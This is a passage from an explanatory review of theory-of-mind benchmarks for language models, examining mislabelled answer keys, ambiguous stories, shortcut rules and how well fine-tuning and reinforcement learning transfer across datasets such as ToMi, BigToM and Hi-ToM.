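By these figures, text-davinci-003 never got both versions of a scenario wrong, and in 73% of scenarios it gave the outdated answer to both. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that models anchor on the character's initial belief when the story states it. When the story left that sentence out, text-davinci-003's true-belief score rose from 27% to 82%, its false-belief score fell to 82%, and it got both right in 65% of scenarios.

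Testing only true beliefs would be no more reliable. On forward-action questions with the initial belief still stated, text-davinci-003 showed the opposite bias, mostly predicting what someone who knew about the change would do. It scored 96% for true beliefs and 31% for false ones, and got both right in 29% of scenarios.

Pairing only catches models whose answers don't change when they should. BigToM's shortcut gets both versions of a forward-belief question right.

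## Ambiguous stories and wrong labels found by human checks

Every scoring rule assumes the answer key is correct. A program wrote ToMi's key and GPT-4 wrote BigToM's, and people who later read the items disagreed with a fair number of the answers. Some labels were wrong, and some stories left out information needed to answer the question.

### Corrections to ToMi

Several later papers use a version of ToMi corrected by Akshatha Arodi and Jackie Cheung (2021) and Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022). According to *Think Twice*, they fixed wrong labels on second-order questions and added sentences stating where each container is.

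Neither *Think Twice* nor Zhang and colleagues, who used the same version, report how many labels changed, and their descriptions of the change differ. "Mislabelled second-order questions" could mean questions with wrong answers in the key, which would lower the score of a reader who answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues write of a "correctly labeled order of reasoning", which sounds more like questions filed under the wrong type. That error would only change which question type the mark is counted under.

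The container sentences state locations that most people would assume. People assume that the green suitcase in the potato story is on the porch because the story would otherwise be pointless, but GPT-4 did not always make such assumptions. *Evaluating GPT-4 Theory of Mind Capabilities*, a LessWrong post by Nathan Labenz and a co-author, gives an example in the original wording. Jackson and Chloe enter a hall, the boots are in the bathtub, Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. GPT-4 answered that Jackson has no idea where the boots are, because nothing in the story puts the bathtub in the hall. This answer is pedantic but defensible, since few halls have a bathtub.

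Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o still made errors on the corrected version of ToMi, answering every memory and reality question correctly but only 80% of first-order and 62% of second-order questions.

### Coming back to a closed drawer

ToMi's unstated rule that anyone in a room knows where everything is matters most when a character leaves and comes back.

Le and colleagues print a second-order story pattern for ToM-bAbI. In a story that follows it, Benjamin leaves the bathroom, Isla moves the cabbage from the green pantry to the red drawer and leaves too, and Benjamin returns. According to the answer key, he will look in the red drawer. But he was away when Isla moved the cabbage, nobody has told him about it, and drawers are usually closed, so he probably wouldn't see it there.

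In the Sally–Anne test, Sally also comes back before the experimenter asks where she will look, but she can't see into Anne's box, so the right answer is the basket. A reader who applies this logic to Benjamin's story will therefore answer incorrectly.

ToMi uses the same pattern for its second-order stories, which make up a third of the dataset. It also occurs in a few true-belief stories, where Sally returns after the move while Anne is still in the room. If the options in each random choice are equally likely, that is one true-belief story in 13. The share of stories in which somebody returns after the move is then

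1/3 + (1/3 × 1/13) = 14/39, or about 36%.

In each of these stories, a reader who thinks containers are closed will be marked wrong on at least the first-order question about the character who returned. That question counts as a true-belief question because the answer key is based on the character having seen the object in its new place. The reader loses about 6% of all questions (one in six, in 36% of stories), and their joint accuracy can't exceed 64%.

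Some reasoning models show a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini on a reworded version of ToMi at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 90.5% and then 99.5%, while its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 38.5% and then 28.5%. A model that reasons longer about who saw what might well answer that a returning character doesn't know about the move. But by the count above, such questions make up only a little over a fifth of the first-order true-belief questions, so they can explain only part of a fall this large.

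ToMi's convention has some merit. If nobody can see into a closed suitcase, Abigail may not have known that the potato was in it to begin with, and most of the questions have no answer. The answer key also seems consistent with the convention. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, SymbolicToM, which keeps a graph of each character's beliefs, matched 98.6% of the corrected labels when used with GPT-4o. That would be unlikely if the treatment of returning characters varied from story to story. However, ToMi doesn't tell the reader about the rule. Prompts like SimToM's, which explain how the rooms work, partly make up for this omission.

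### GPT-4's 68 disagreements with ToMi's key

The LessWrong post is also the most detailed check of ToMi's labels. Labenz and his co-author gave GPT-4 a chain-of-thought prompt with six rules about the stories, such as that characters stay where they are until the story moves them. GPT-4's answer matched the key on 282 of 350 questions (80.6%). They then read its reasoning on the other 68 and sorted the causes:

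| Cause of the disagreement | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answer key was wrong | 27 |
| GPT-4 didn't accept that a character knew where the object was at the start | 13 |
| GPT-4 understood the events but drew the wrong conclusion about a belief | 8 |
| GPT-4 named the room instead of the container | 7 |
| GPT-4 lost track of where a character was | 6 |
| Other | 7 |

Only eight of the 68 answers marked wrong were failures of theory of mind in the strict sense. In the largest group, which made up 7.7% of all the questions, the two authors thought GPT-4's answers were right. Without those questions, GPT-4's score rises to 87.3%.

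They print none of the 27 as examples, but their own rules may explain some of them. Under the prompt's rules, characters know what happens in the room they are in and don't know what happened elsewhere. The prompt has no rule that a character who comes back sees what has changed. GPT-4 could follow these rules, conclude that Benjamin will look in the old place, and contradict the key. The two authors, using the same rules, would agree with GPT-4. If the 350 questions were a typical sample, about 21 of them would concern a returning character. Many of the 27 "wrong" labels may therefore be cases where the key follows a convention missing from the prompt. Others could be the second-order labels that later researchers corrected.

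The two authors only examined questions where GPT-4's answer was marked wrong, so they would have missed any faulty label that matched its answer. Their count is a minimum in that respect, like the counts by Vendrow and colleagues for other benchmarks. But it may be too high as a count of plain errors if many of the 27 depend on an unstated convention.

They also suspected that the stories' odd settings caused some of GPT-4's errors. In one story, it answered that people in a crawlspace could not know what was in a cupboard, but it answered correctly when they changed the crawlspace to a kitchen. They then replaced the names and places with single letters in all the questions it had missed. With the 27 disputed questions excluded, GPT-4 now answered 33 of the 41 remaining missed questions correctly, which raised its score from 87.3% to 97.5%.

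Much of this gain may come from GPT-4 having a second try. Its answers varied from run to run, even at the setting meant to prevent this. When the authors repeated 20 of the missed questions ten times each without changing the wording, GPT-4 was right 48% of the time. At that rate, it would have got about 20 of the 41 right by answering again. The letters probably helped, but a fair test would also have used them on the questions GPT-4 had already answered correctly.

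### How Gandhi and colleagues checked BigToM

BigToM's stories state what the character noticed, which avoids ToMi's problem with closed drawers, at least in the forward conditions. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, so some may not make sense. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items contain common-sense errors.

Two of BigToM's creators independently rated 100 of its 200 templates in all 25 conditions. One judged that 92% followed the assigned structure, and the other 96%. Their average ratings for whether the stories tested the intended behaviour were 4.33 and 4.35 out of 5. These are good scores, but the raters were judging their own dataset.

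Two hundred people recruited online also rated whether items were easy to understand, coherent and unambiguous. They rated 200 BigToM items, 50 items written by researchers, and 50 from SocialIQa, a dataset of questions that online workers wrote about social situations. Each item received 20 ratings. BigToM scored highest on all three criteria. On lack of ambiguity, it scored about 1.5 points higher than SocialIQa and 0.3 higher than the researchers' items.

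But all 200 BigToM items were forward-belief questions, so the ratings are no guide to the less clear-cut backward-belief questions.

For those questions, the best evidence from the original paper is human accuracy, which was 82% on true-belief items and 72% on false-belief items. Only twenty people took part, each answering 40 questions after one worked example. If the questions were spread evenly over the six main conditions, each percentage is based on about 130 answers and could easily be off by seven points. GPT-4, given no examples, matched the answer key on 77% of the false-belief items, slightly more often than people did. Because people's answers to these items differed from the key more than a quarter of the time, GPT-4's higher score does not necessarily show better social reasoning.

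### Azola's package and Kavya's roses

Gandhi and colleagues print a backward-belief item on which a reasonable reader can disagree with the answer key. Azola, a teacher, has ordered a book and believes it is in the package on her doorstep. The wind blows the package away, and a neighbour replaces it with one containing a scarf. The item then reads, "Azola retrieves the original package with the book." The reader must say whether Azola believes the package contains the book or a scarf.

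The answer key lists "the scarf" as correct. In the template, a character who knows about the change acts on it, so Azola's going after the original package is meant to show that she knows what is on her doorstep. But when the question is asked, she has just retrieved the package containing the book, and "the package" most naturally refers to that one. A reader who answers "the book" has understood the story but is marked wrong. Asking about "the package now on her doorstep" would have fixed the item.

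An item that Zhang and colleagues use to explain their method has another fault. Kavya, a florist, has some fresh roses. "Unbeknownst to her a mischievous monkey" gets into the shop and nibbles them. She starts arranging a bouquet with the roses, and the reader is asked whether she believes they are fresh. The word "unbeknownst" reveals the answer, which the reader is supposed to infer from what Kavya does.

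The true-belief version is probably worse. If it has the same sentence about the monkey, a reader would learn that the monkey came without Kavya's knowledge and then see her act as if she knew about the damage. She could have discovered it later, but the story would at least be confusing. GPT-4 was instructed not to mention the character in that sentence, and an automatic check of the template's structure wouldn't catch the mistake.

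Swapping sentences can also leave a question that doesn't fit its story. In one of the controls, Naveen, a baker, listens to a street musician and then starts baking. The question is whether he believes the oven is at the right temperature or has cooled down because of the power outage. This version has no power outage, because the musician replaced it. The right answer is still easy to find, so this fault probably causes few wrong answers.

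### Two scores for GPT-4o

Kim and colleagues noticed incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM, so they sampled 100 items from each of the six main conditions and recruited 510 participants to answer 30 items each. They kept only the items with an agreement rate above 90%, which left 249 of the 600. GPT-4o scored 98.0% on those items, making five mistakes.

Yi and colleagues credit 82.42% for GPT-4o and 86.33% for Gemini 2.0 to the same paper, but both figures match the results of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal. Zhang and colleagues used all 200 items from each of the same six conditions, 1,200 in total, without filtering.

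Could wrong labels account for the difference? Suppose a reader gives the truly correct answer with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the labels are flipped. She gets a mark when she is right and the label is good, or when she is wrong and the label is flipped:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Solving for *e* gives

e = (a − observed accuracy) / (2a − 1).

For a reader who is right 98% of the time to score 82%, about one label in six would have to be wrong (0.16 / 0.96 ≈ 0.17). Gandhi and colleagues estimate a 3% rate of common-sense errors. Even if every such error flipped a label, the same reader would still score 95%.

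If the doubtful items are ambiguous rather than mislabeled, she would match the label on half of them by chance. About a third of the items would then have to be ambiguous to lower her score to 82%.

The formula wrongly treats the 249 items as a fair sample of the 1,200. Kim and colleagues report an average of 13 ratings per item. (With 510 people answering 30 items each, it should be about 25, and they don't explain the difference.) With 13 ratings, an item needs at least 12 matching answers to pass. If every participant had a 10% chance of answering a clear item wrongly, 38% of clear items would fail. The participants had no tutorial, so such mistakes were probably not rare. The 351 discarded items are therefore not all faulty. Kim and colleagues write that the ones they looked at "often contained incoherent stories or debatable answer options", but they don't count either.

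The filter also favours some conditions over others. This table compares people's answers with the models' scores, in per cent:

| | People, Gandhi and colleagues | People, Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, true belief | – | 84 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Forward, false belief | – | 81.5 | 88.5 | 93.75 |
| Backward, true belief | 82 | 68 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| Backward, false belief | 72 | 79 | 62.0 | 68.5 |

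(The comparison assumes that "agreement" in the paper by Kim and colleagues means agreement with the key, which they don't spell out. Their forward figures are averages of the belief and action questions.)

On questions about false beliefs, agreement was 94% for forward-belief items but only 69% for forward-action items, so the forward-belief items were much more likely to survive the filter. Backward-belief questions make up a third of the 1,200 items but 71% of GPT-4o's mistakes, so a sample with fewer of them would raise its score even if every label were correct. GPT-4o averaged 92% on the forward questions alone, so a filtered set without any backward questions could account for about 10 of the 16 points between the two scores. Kim and colleagues don't report how many items of each type they kept or how GPT-4o did on the ones they discarded. Those figures would largely show how much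 of the gap comes from the mix of questions rather than from faulty items.

Even within one condition, filtering by agreement tends to keep the easier items. A question that requires an extra step of reasoning may have a correct answer that two people in 13 still get wrong. GPT-4o scored 98.0%, so it rarely goes wrong on items where almost everyone agrees, but this score is much weaker evidence of how well it handles harder items that also have a correct answer.

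Wrong labels also can't explain all of GPT-4o's mistakes on backward belief. Participants in the original study matched the key on 77% of these items on average, so even if they made no mistakes, at most 23% of the labels were wrong. With that many wrong labels, a reader who is right 98% of the time would still score about 76%. GPT-4o scored 63% on its own and 76% with AutoToM on the same questions. Its 82.42% therefore reflects its own errors as well as doubtful items.

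### GPT-4 as author and test-taker

*Think Twice* also suggests that GPT-4 may score high on BigToM partly because it wrote the stories. But Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well on items written by Claude 2 as on its own.

They also tested whether either model did better on items it had written, and found no significant advantage (p = 0.62). But with so few items from Claude 2, they could have missed a modest one. GPT-4's odds of answering correctly were about three times Claude 2's, whichever model had written the test. In one condition (forward action about a false belief, without the character's initial belief), GPT-4 scored 81% on its own items and 64% on Claude 2's. That difference may be chance, since the 64% is based on 30 items and there were many conditions to compare.

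This is a good reply to the objection that GPT-4 found its own stories easier to understand, but it is weaker where the answer is debatable, as with Azola's package. GPT-4 also wrote the key, so the "correct" answer to such an item is whichever reading GPT-4 used when it wrote the key, and a model with similar habits may choose the same reading even if the story doesn't favor it. Claude 2's items don't rule this out, because the two models may share those habits. A more direct test would check whether GPT-4 matches the key more often than people or other models do on the items where people disagree. The ratings that Kim and colleagues collected would make this possible.

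## Whether success carries over to reworded stories and other datasets

To test whether success on these stories carries over, researchers have rewritten test stories and checked whether scores hold up. They have also trained models on one dataset and tested them on others.

### The same events in different words

Sclar and colleagues, who built SymbolicToM, also made ParaphrasedToMi, a version of ToMi with more varied wording. They used GPT-3 to reword each of ToMi's sentence patterns, then removed the rewordings they considered incorrect, which left 9 to 38 per pattern. "Abigail exited the porch" can become "Abigail bolted from the porch", and "The potato is in the green suitcase" can become "The green suitcase is safeguarding the potato".

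Models trained on ToMi did much worse on ParaphrasedToMi, which rewords its stories. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it then answered 98.5% of ToMi's questions correctly. Its accuracy on false-belief questions fell by 40 points on ParaphrasedToMi. A network that Arodi and Cheung had designed for such stories averaged 92.3% on ToMi and lost 54 points on ParaphrasedToMi.

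Fine-tuning GPT-3 on ToMi raised its accuracy on some new plots and lowered it on others, even though every sentence followed ToMi's original patterns. In one set of test stories, an object passes through four containers and the two characters are in the room together only briefly. The fine-tuned model answered 32% of the questions about these stories correctly, compared with 57% without fine-tuning. On stories with three active characters, however, fine-tuning raised the score from 39% to 68%. Because fine-tuning did not help consistently, the model had probably learned patterns particular to ToMi.

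Kim and colleagues later gave ParaphrasedToMi to models that they had not trained on it. These are some of the results from 2025, in per cent:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, weighted hypotheses | 84.5 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
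| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

(The averages cover only belief questions. All the models answered nearly all the factual questions correctly.)

Without reasoning, GPT-4o mostly named the object's current location, as GPT-4 had done on ToMi. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini mostly named the previous location. Its average stayed at 64% at every effort level, so longer reasoning changed which location it named more often without making it better at telling false beliefs from true ones. OpenAI's o1 improved with effort, from 67.8% at low to 73.0% at high.

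Kim and colleagues call this a "performance trade-off" but do not establish its cause. They suggest that the benefits of training reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming don't carry over to social reasoning. They propose studying how reinforcement learning affects the balance between the two scores.

Their other results suggest that deciding what each character perceived is a large part of the difficulty. Their weighted-hypothesis method has a separate step for this, and removing that step lowered the average score on ParaphrasedToMi by 13 to 20 points for the three models they tested. Longer reasoning did not make up for this step, as DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.7 lines of thought before a wrong answer and 6.2 before a right one.

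### How an unclear answer key could produce the same pattern

A reader who doubts that a character saw the object being moved will name the old container, which is the right answer to false-belief questions and the wrong answer to true-belief ones. Anything in the stories that gives a careful reader this doubt will therefore raise the false-belief score and lower the true-belief score.

In ToMi, such doubt is reasonable when a character comes back after the move, which happens in a little over a fifth of the first-order true-belief questions. ParaphrasedToMi adds more doubt because its 21 wordings for entering a room include "approached" and "came by", and someone who approached the porch may never have stepped onto it. If the program uses all the wordings equally often, this affects about one entrance in ten. Together, the two problems could lead a careful reader to answer up to about 30%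 of the first-order true-belief questions incorrectly.

The results are consistent with a limit of about that size. In Kim and colleagues' main table, no model that scored 80% or more on false beliefs scored above 72% on true ones, whatever the prompt. But o3-mini at high effort got 71.5% of the true-belief questions wrong, so an unclear answer key probably explains less than half of its errors. One could check this by looking only at questions about characters who clearly entered the room and never left. If o3-mini also names the old container there, the answer key does not explain those errors.

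Changing the nouns in a story can also change the sensible answer. Sclar and colleagues showed 20 people a ToMi story in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object out of a basket. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. When the object was a hat and Oliver moved it to a box, 80% of the answers matched the key. When it was an apple and he moved it to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because people expect a pantry to be in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple. The gap is large, even though the sample is tiny. A model whose answer changes with the nouns may therefore be responding to the story as people do.

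### Ullman's alterations

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changes a detail in each of two stories so that the usual answer becomes wrong, whereas a paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged. Kosinski had used the original stories as evidence that GPT-3.5 had theory of mind. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman measured the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each way of completing a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of".

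In the original stories, GPT-3.5 gave 99% to "chocolate" and 98% to "basket", both correct. It gave nearly the same answers after each of these changes:

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent. | 95% |
| Sam cannot read. | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes her. | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself. | 87% |
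| The cat's containers are transparent. | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them. | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat. | 99% |

Small changes to the prompt also affected the model's answers. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 was correctly more likely to write "popcorn" than "chocolate" after "She loves eating". An earlier version of the paper had reported an error on this completion as well, which Ullman traced to an accidental double space in the prompt.

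Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average suggests. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones, and a score of over 99% would hide that. The argument is sound if the altered items are clear, but some of the cat stories are less clear than they look because they keep the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". John may have seen the cat through the transparent box by then, or heard about the move from Mark, but the sentence could still lead a reader to think he is mistaken.

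Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, extended the alterations to a set of 183 items. These are the scores on the items like the cat story, in per cent:

| | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief stories | – | 97.5 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | – | 83.3 |
| Question about the other person | 93.8 | 68.8 |
| "On" instead of "in" | 71.4 | 0 |
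| Transparent containers | 66.7 | 0 |

GPT-4, the newer model, was nearly perfect on the familiar stories but got every item wrong on two of the alterations. Each row averages only about 15 items, but a model guessing between two answers would be very unlikely to get them all wrong.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. People seldom write down the obvious, so a story in which someone sees a cat and knows where it is would be unusual in training data. Newer models have also learned to follow instructions helpfully, which may lead them to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character can't read.

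### A sentence about what the character can see

Gandhi and colleagues reply, as in the beer-bottle example, that GPT-4 misjudged what the character could see, and that adding a sentence stating what the character can see helps. They say this in a footnote, give no figures and discuss only transparent containers. Their reply doesn't cover GPT-3.5's answer about Mark, who didn't need to see the box to know where he had put the cat.

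A later study supports them on transparency. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps, so that each version tested a different explanation for the failures. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that a person who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how a model processes a story that explicitly states who can see whom. The model forms an internal marker for the relation between the two characters, then uses it to look up information about the watched character and update its representation of the watcher's beliefs. This could be why an explicit sentence helps, since it supplies information that the model can already use but often fails to infer.

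The disagreement is partly about what theory of mind includes. Ullman counts understanding perceptual access as part of it, and notes that young children have this understanding. If he is right, the added sentence supplies part of the inference that the test was meant to examine, whereas if Gandhi and colleagues are right, it removes a distraction. In either case, success on stories that state what a character noticed, as most of BigToM's do, is weak evidence that a model will succeed on stories that leave it out.

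### What rewording can tell about memorised test items

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that GPT-4's training data probably included earlier theory-of-mind datasets and that the model may have memorised their wording. Shapira and colleagues found that the best models tended to do better on older datasets, possibly because models have had more opportunity to train on them, or because researchers have made newer datasets harder as models have improved. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data contained test items from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, but nobody outside the company can search that data for other test items.

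Rewording the stories is an indirect check for memorisation. If a model relies on remembering exact sentences, its score should fall when the sentences change. But a fall doesn't prove memorisation, because the new wording may be harder or less clear. If the score doesn't fall, the model probably isn't relying on exact recall, but it may still have learned that characters in such stories usually look in the old place. Ullman's question about Mark tests for that kind of familiarity, and GPT-3.5 failed it.

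There is little sign that GPT-4o memorised ToMi's answers. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, it averaged 71% on belief questions from the corrected version. In another team's test on ParaphrasedToMi, it averaged 59.5% without reasoning and 67.0% with chain of thought. The drop is modest, and the two teams used different set-ups. The 71% score is more informative than this drop, because a model that had memorised the answers would have scored far higher.

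Comparing dates can rule out memorisation more firmly than rewording the stories can. Gandhi and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on BigToM, which they published that June, so the model can't have seen the items during training. This argument doesn't apply to models trained after BigToM was published.

### Training on stories from Hi-ToM's generator

To test what models learn from these datasets, Lu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), on 3,200 items. Hi-ToM's generator produced 2,000 of the items, with questions up to the third order. The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, whose program searches for stories that are difficult for models.

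They trained each model in two ways. One was plain fine-tuning, in which the model learns to produce the correct answer to each question without any reasoning. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes 16 attempts at each question and a program scores them:

reward = ±1 for the required format + ±2 for the answer

An attempt in the right format scores 3 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Training then makes attempts more likely if they scored above the average for that question and less likely if they scored below it. If all 16 attempts are properly formatted and 4 are correct, the average is (4 × 3 − 12) / 16 = 0, so training makes the 4 correct attempts more likely.

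These are the scores before and after training, in per cent ("7B long" is a version of the 7B model that accepts longer texts):

| Model | Fourth-order: before | RL | Fine-tuning | ToMi: before | RL | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.83 | 85.83 | 88.17 | 29.38 | 54.25 | 77.79 |
| 1.5B | 25.17 | 89.33 | 86.17 | 54.12 | 75.89 | 76.33 |
| 3B | 27.50 | 88.17 | 92.67 | 47.78 | 80.18 | 79.55 |
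| 7B | 28.83 | 82.83 | 94.00 | 54.65 | 73.99 | 80.85 |
| 7B long | 17.83 | 94.50 | 93.67 | 54.85 | 81.08 | 81.10 |

Training raised the smallest model's score on fourth-order questions from 23.83% to 85.83%, although the training data included no fourth-order questions. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 46% on the same questions without this training.

The small models' written reasoning makes it unclear what they had learned. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model's responses were 88.4% shorter, but its score on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. In one example, the 0.5B model copied the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions instead of writing out any reasoning, then answered a fourth-order question correctly.

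Lu and colleagues think the 7B models learned something better. GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% when they gave it the long-text model's reasoning. It still scored 77.3% when they removed the final sentence of that reasoning, which often contains the answer. However, in the example they print, the correct container appears several times before the conclusion, so GPT-4o-mini could have copied it from there.

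Plain fine-tuning worked about as well as reinforcement learning and often better, even though it didn't require the models to reason. But it nearly eliminated their ability to solve school mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning barely reduced that ability. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without explicitly simulating what the characters believe.

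### Why fourth-order questions can be the easiest

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, ran a similar experiment with reinforcement learning on a 7B model. After training on Hi-ToM questions of the first three orders, the model scored 73.3% on first-order questions, 77.5% on second-order, 86.7% on third-order and 94.2% on fourth-order, which it had not been trained on. People find questions with more nested beliefs harder, but the model scored higher on them, so Sarangi and Salam suspect that it had found a pattern in the stories.

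A model could produce such a pattern by ignoring the names in the question and always giving the object's location when the first character left. Suppose five characters leave a room one at a time, as in the pear story, and a question names *n* of them at random. The correct answer is where the object was when the first of those *n* people left. The chance that this person was also the first of all five to leave is *n*/5, so the model would be right at least 80% of the time on fourth-order questions and at least 20% of the time on first-order ones. It would also sometimes be right by luck, because the object doesn't move between every pair of departures.

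Sarangi and Salam also trained a model on fourth-order questions alone. Its scores, in per cent, rise in much the same steps:

| Question order | Minimum for the rule | Trained on fourth-order questions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 35.0 | 65.8 |
| Second | 40 | 52.5 | 48.3 |
| Third | 60 | 73.3 | 29.2 |
| Fourth | 80 | 85.8 | 34.2 |

They did not test this rule, and the calculation depends on the names being random. Still, a model that had learned to reason about four nested beliefs should not lose 31 points on questions about a single belief. The model trained on all three lower orders answered 73.3% of first-order questions correctly, so it must have made some use of the names. But even that model needed to track only one character to answer a fourth-order question. Success on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions after training on lower orders is therefore poor evidence of deeper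 reasoning, both in this experiment and in Lu and colleagues'.

### Why ToMi scores stopped near 81%

ToMi was the only dataset in Lu and colleagues' tests that had not contributed to the training stories. Their best score on it was 81.1%, and nine of the ten trained models scored between 74% and 81%. The 2019 entity network, a far smaller model trained on ToMi itself, averaged 90.6%.

The long-text model's 26-point gain on ToMi is still substantial, but belief reasoning may not account for all of it. Hi-ToM closely resembles ToMi. Both use short sentences about people who enter, exit and move objects, and some of the containers are the same. Training on Hi-ToM also teaches a model to answer with a container rather than a room, which matters because Lu and colleagues gave no answer options.

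The ToMi scores aren't broken down by question type, so the remaining errors are hard to explain. Some may come from stories in which a character leaves a room and returns. The reinforcement learning instructions include a rule that a character witnesses everything before leaving a room, but no rule about what a character learns on coming back. By the earlier estimate, this omission could cause errors on at most about 6% of the questions, a third of the shortfall.

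### Training on ExploreToM

Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM alone and then tested them on Hi-ToM. They used fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning with answers only. The results, in per cent, were:

| | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
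| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

With all three methods, the 3B model scored above 93% on ExploreToM and below 33% on Hi-ToM. The 7B model followed the same pattern, and after training it scored almost no higher than the 3B model on ExploreToM. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning simple rules doesn't require a large model. One rule their audit had found for ExploreToM was to name the last container mentioned. That rule would do badly on Hi-ToM, where the answer is often an earlier container.

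These results seem to contradict those of Lu and colleagues, whose models improved greatly on Hi-ToM. But Hi-ToM was a new kind of test only for Zhong and colleagues' models, because Lu and colleagues had taken nearly two thirds of their training items from Hi-ToM's generator.

Sarangi and Salam found both patterns with the same 7B model and training method. Training on Hi-ToM raised the model's overall Hi-ToM score from 44.4% to 82.9%, while training on ExploreToM alone lowered it from 44.4% to 37.1%. Training on both gave 81.2%, so adding ExploreToM did little harm when the model also trained on Hi-ToM stories.

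Training also failed to transfer to OpenToM, a set of longer stories written by a language model. The untrained model scored 59.2% with chain of thought, and its score stayed between 57% and 62% after training on each of the seven combinations of data. The benefit disappeared even when only the form of the question changed. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised the score on them from 27.0% to 91.5%, but the score fell from 43.0% to 40.9% on questions about the same conversations that asked for a list of the people who knew something.

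### Training on datasets without a known shortcut

Zhong and colleagues blame the training data for these failures. They repeated the experiment with datasets that had passed their audit, including OpenToM and ToMATO. These are the results for 7B models trained only on OpenToM, in per cent:

| | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.1 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
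| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning now performed best, and it was the only method that clearly improved scores on both of the other datasets. It also carried over better from first-order to second-order questions. Models trained only on OpenToM's first-order questions answered 74.3% of its second-order questions correctly with reinforcement learning and 65.3% with fine-tuning, up from 45.7% before training.

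Zhong and colleagues think that the choice of datasets largely explains why Lu and colleagues found no such advantage for reinforcement learning. A model gains little from reasoning when a short rule gives most of the answers. However, Zhong and colleagues' own comparison slightly favours reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned models were trained on answers without any reasoning. Fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning might have done better, but they left it out because such examples are expensive to collect.

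Transfer was also limited. Training on ToMATO raised the ToMATO score by 22.5 points to 90.0%, while training on OpenToM raised it by only 2.9 points. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is larger but harder to interpret, because ExploreToM has shortcuts.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the trained models on altered stories, much as Ullman had done. They used GPT-5 to change a decisive detail in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. On OpenToM, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, and the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%.

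A model that ignores the decisive detail can't get both versions of a story right. If *a* is the accuracy on the original stories and *c* the accuracy on the altered ones, the share of pairs with two correct answers must be at least *a* + *c* − 1. Dividing by *a* gives the smallest possible share of correctly answered originals that the model also gets right after the change:

(*a* + *c* − 1) / *a*

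This comes to 59% for fine-tuning and 79% for reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the errors remaining after reinforcement learning came from edits that had left the correct answer unclear.

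## Newer benchmarks and what they still measure

Most benchmarks published since BigToM were designed to fix a particular weakness of the older tests. These fixes usually made the tests harder, at least for a while, but much of the added difficulty has little to do with reasoning about other minds.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

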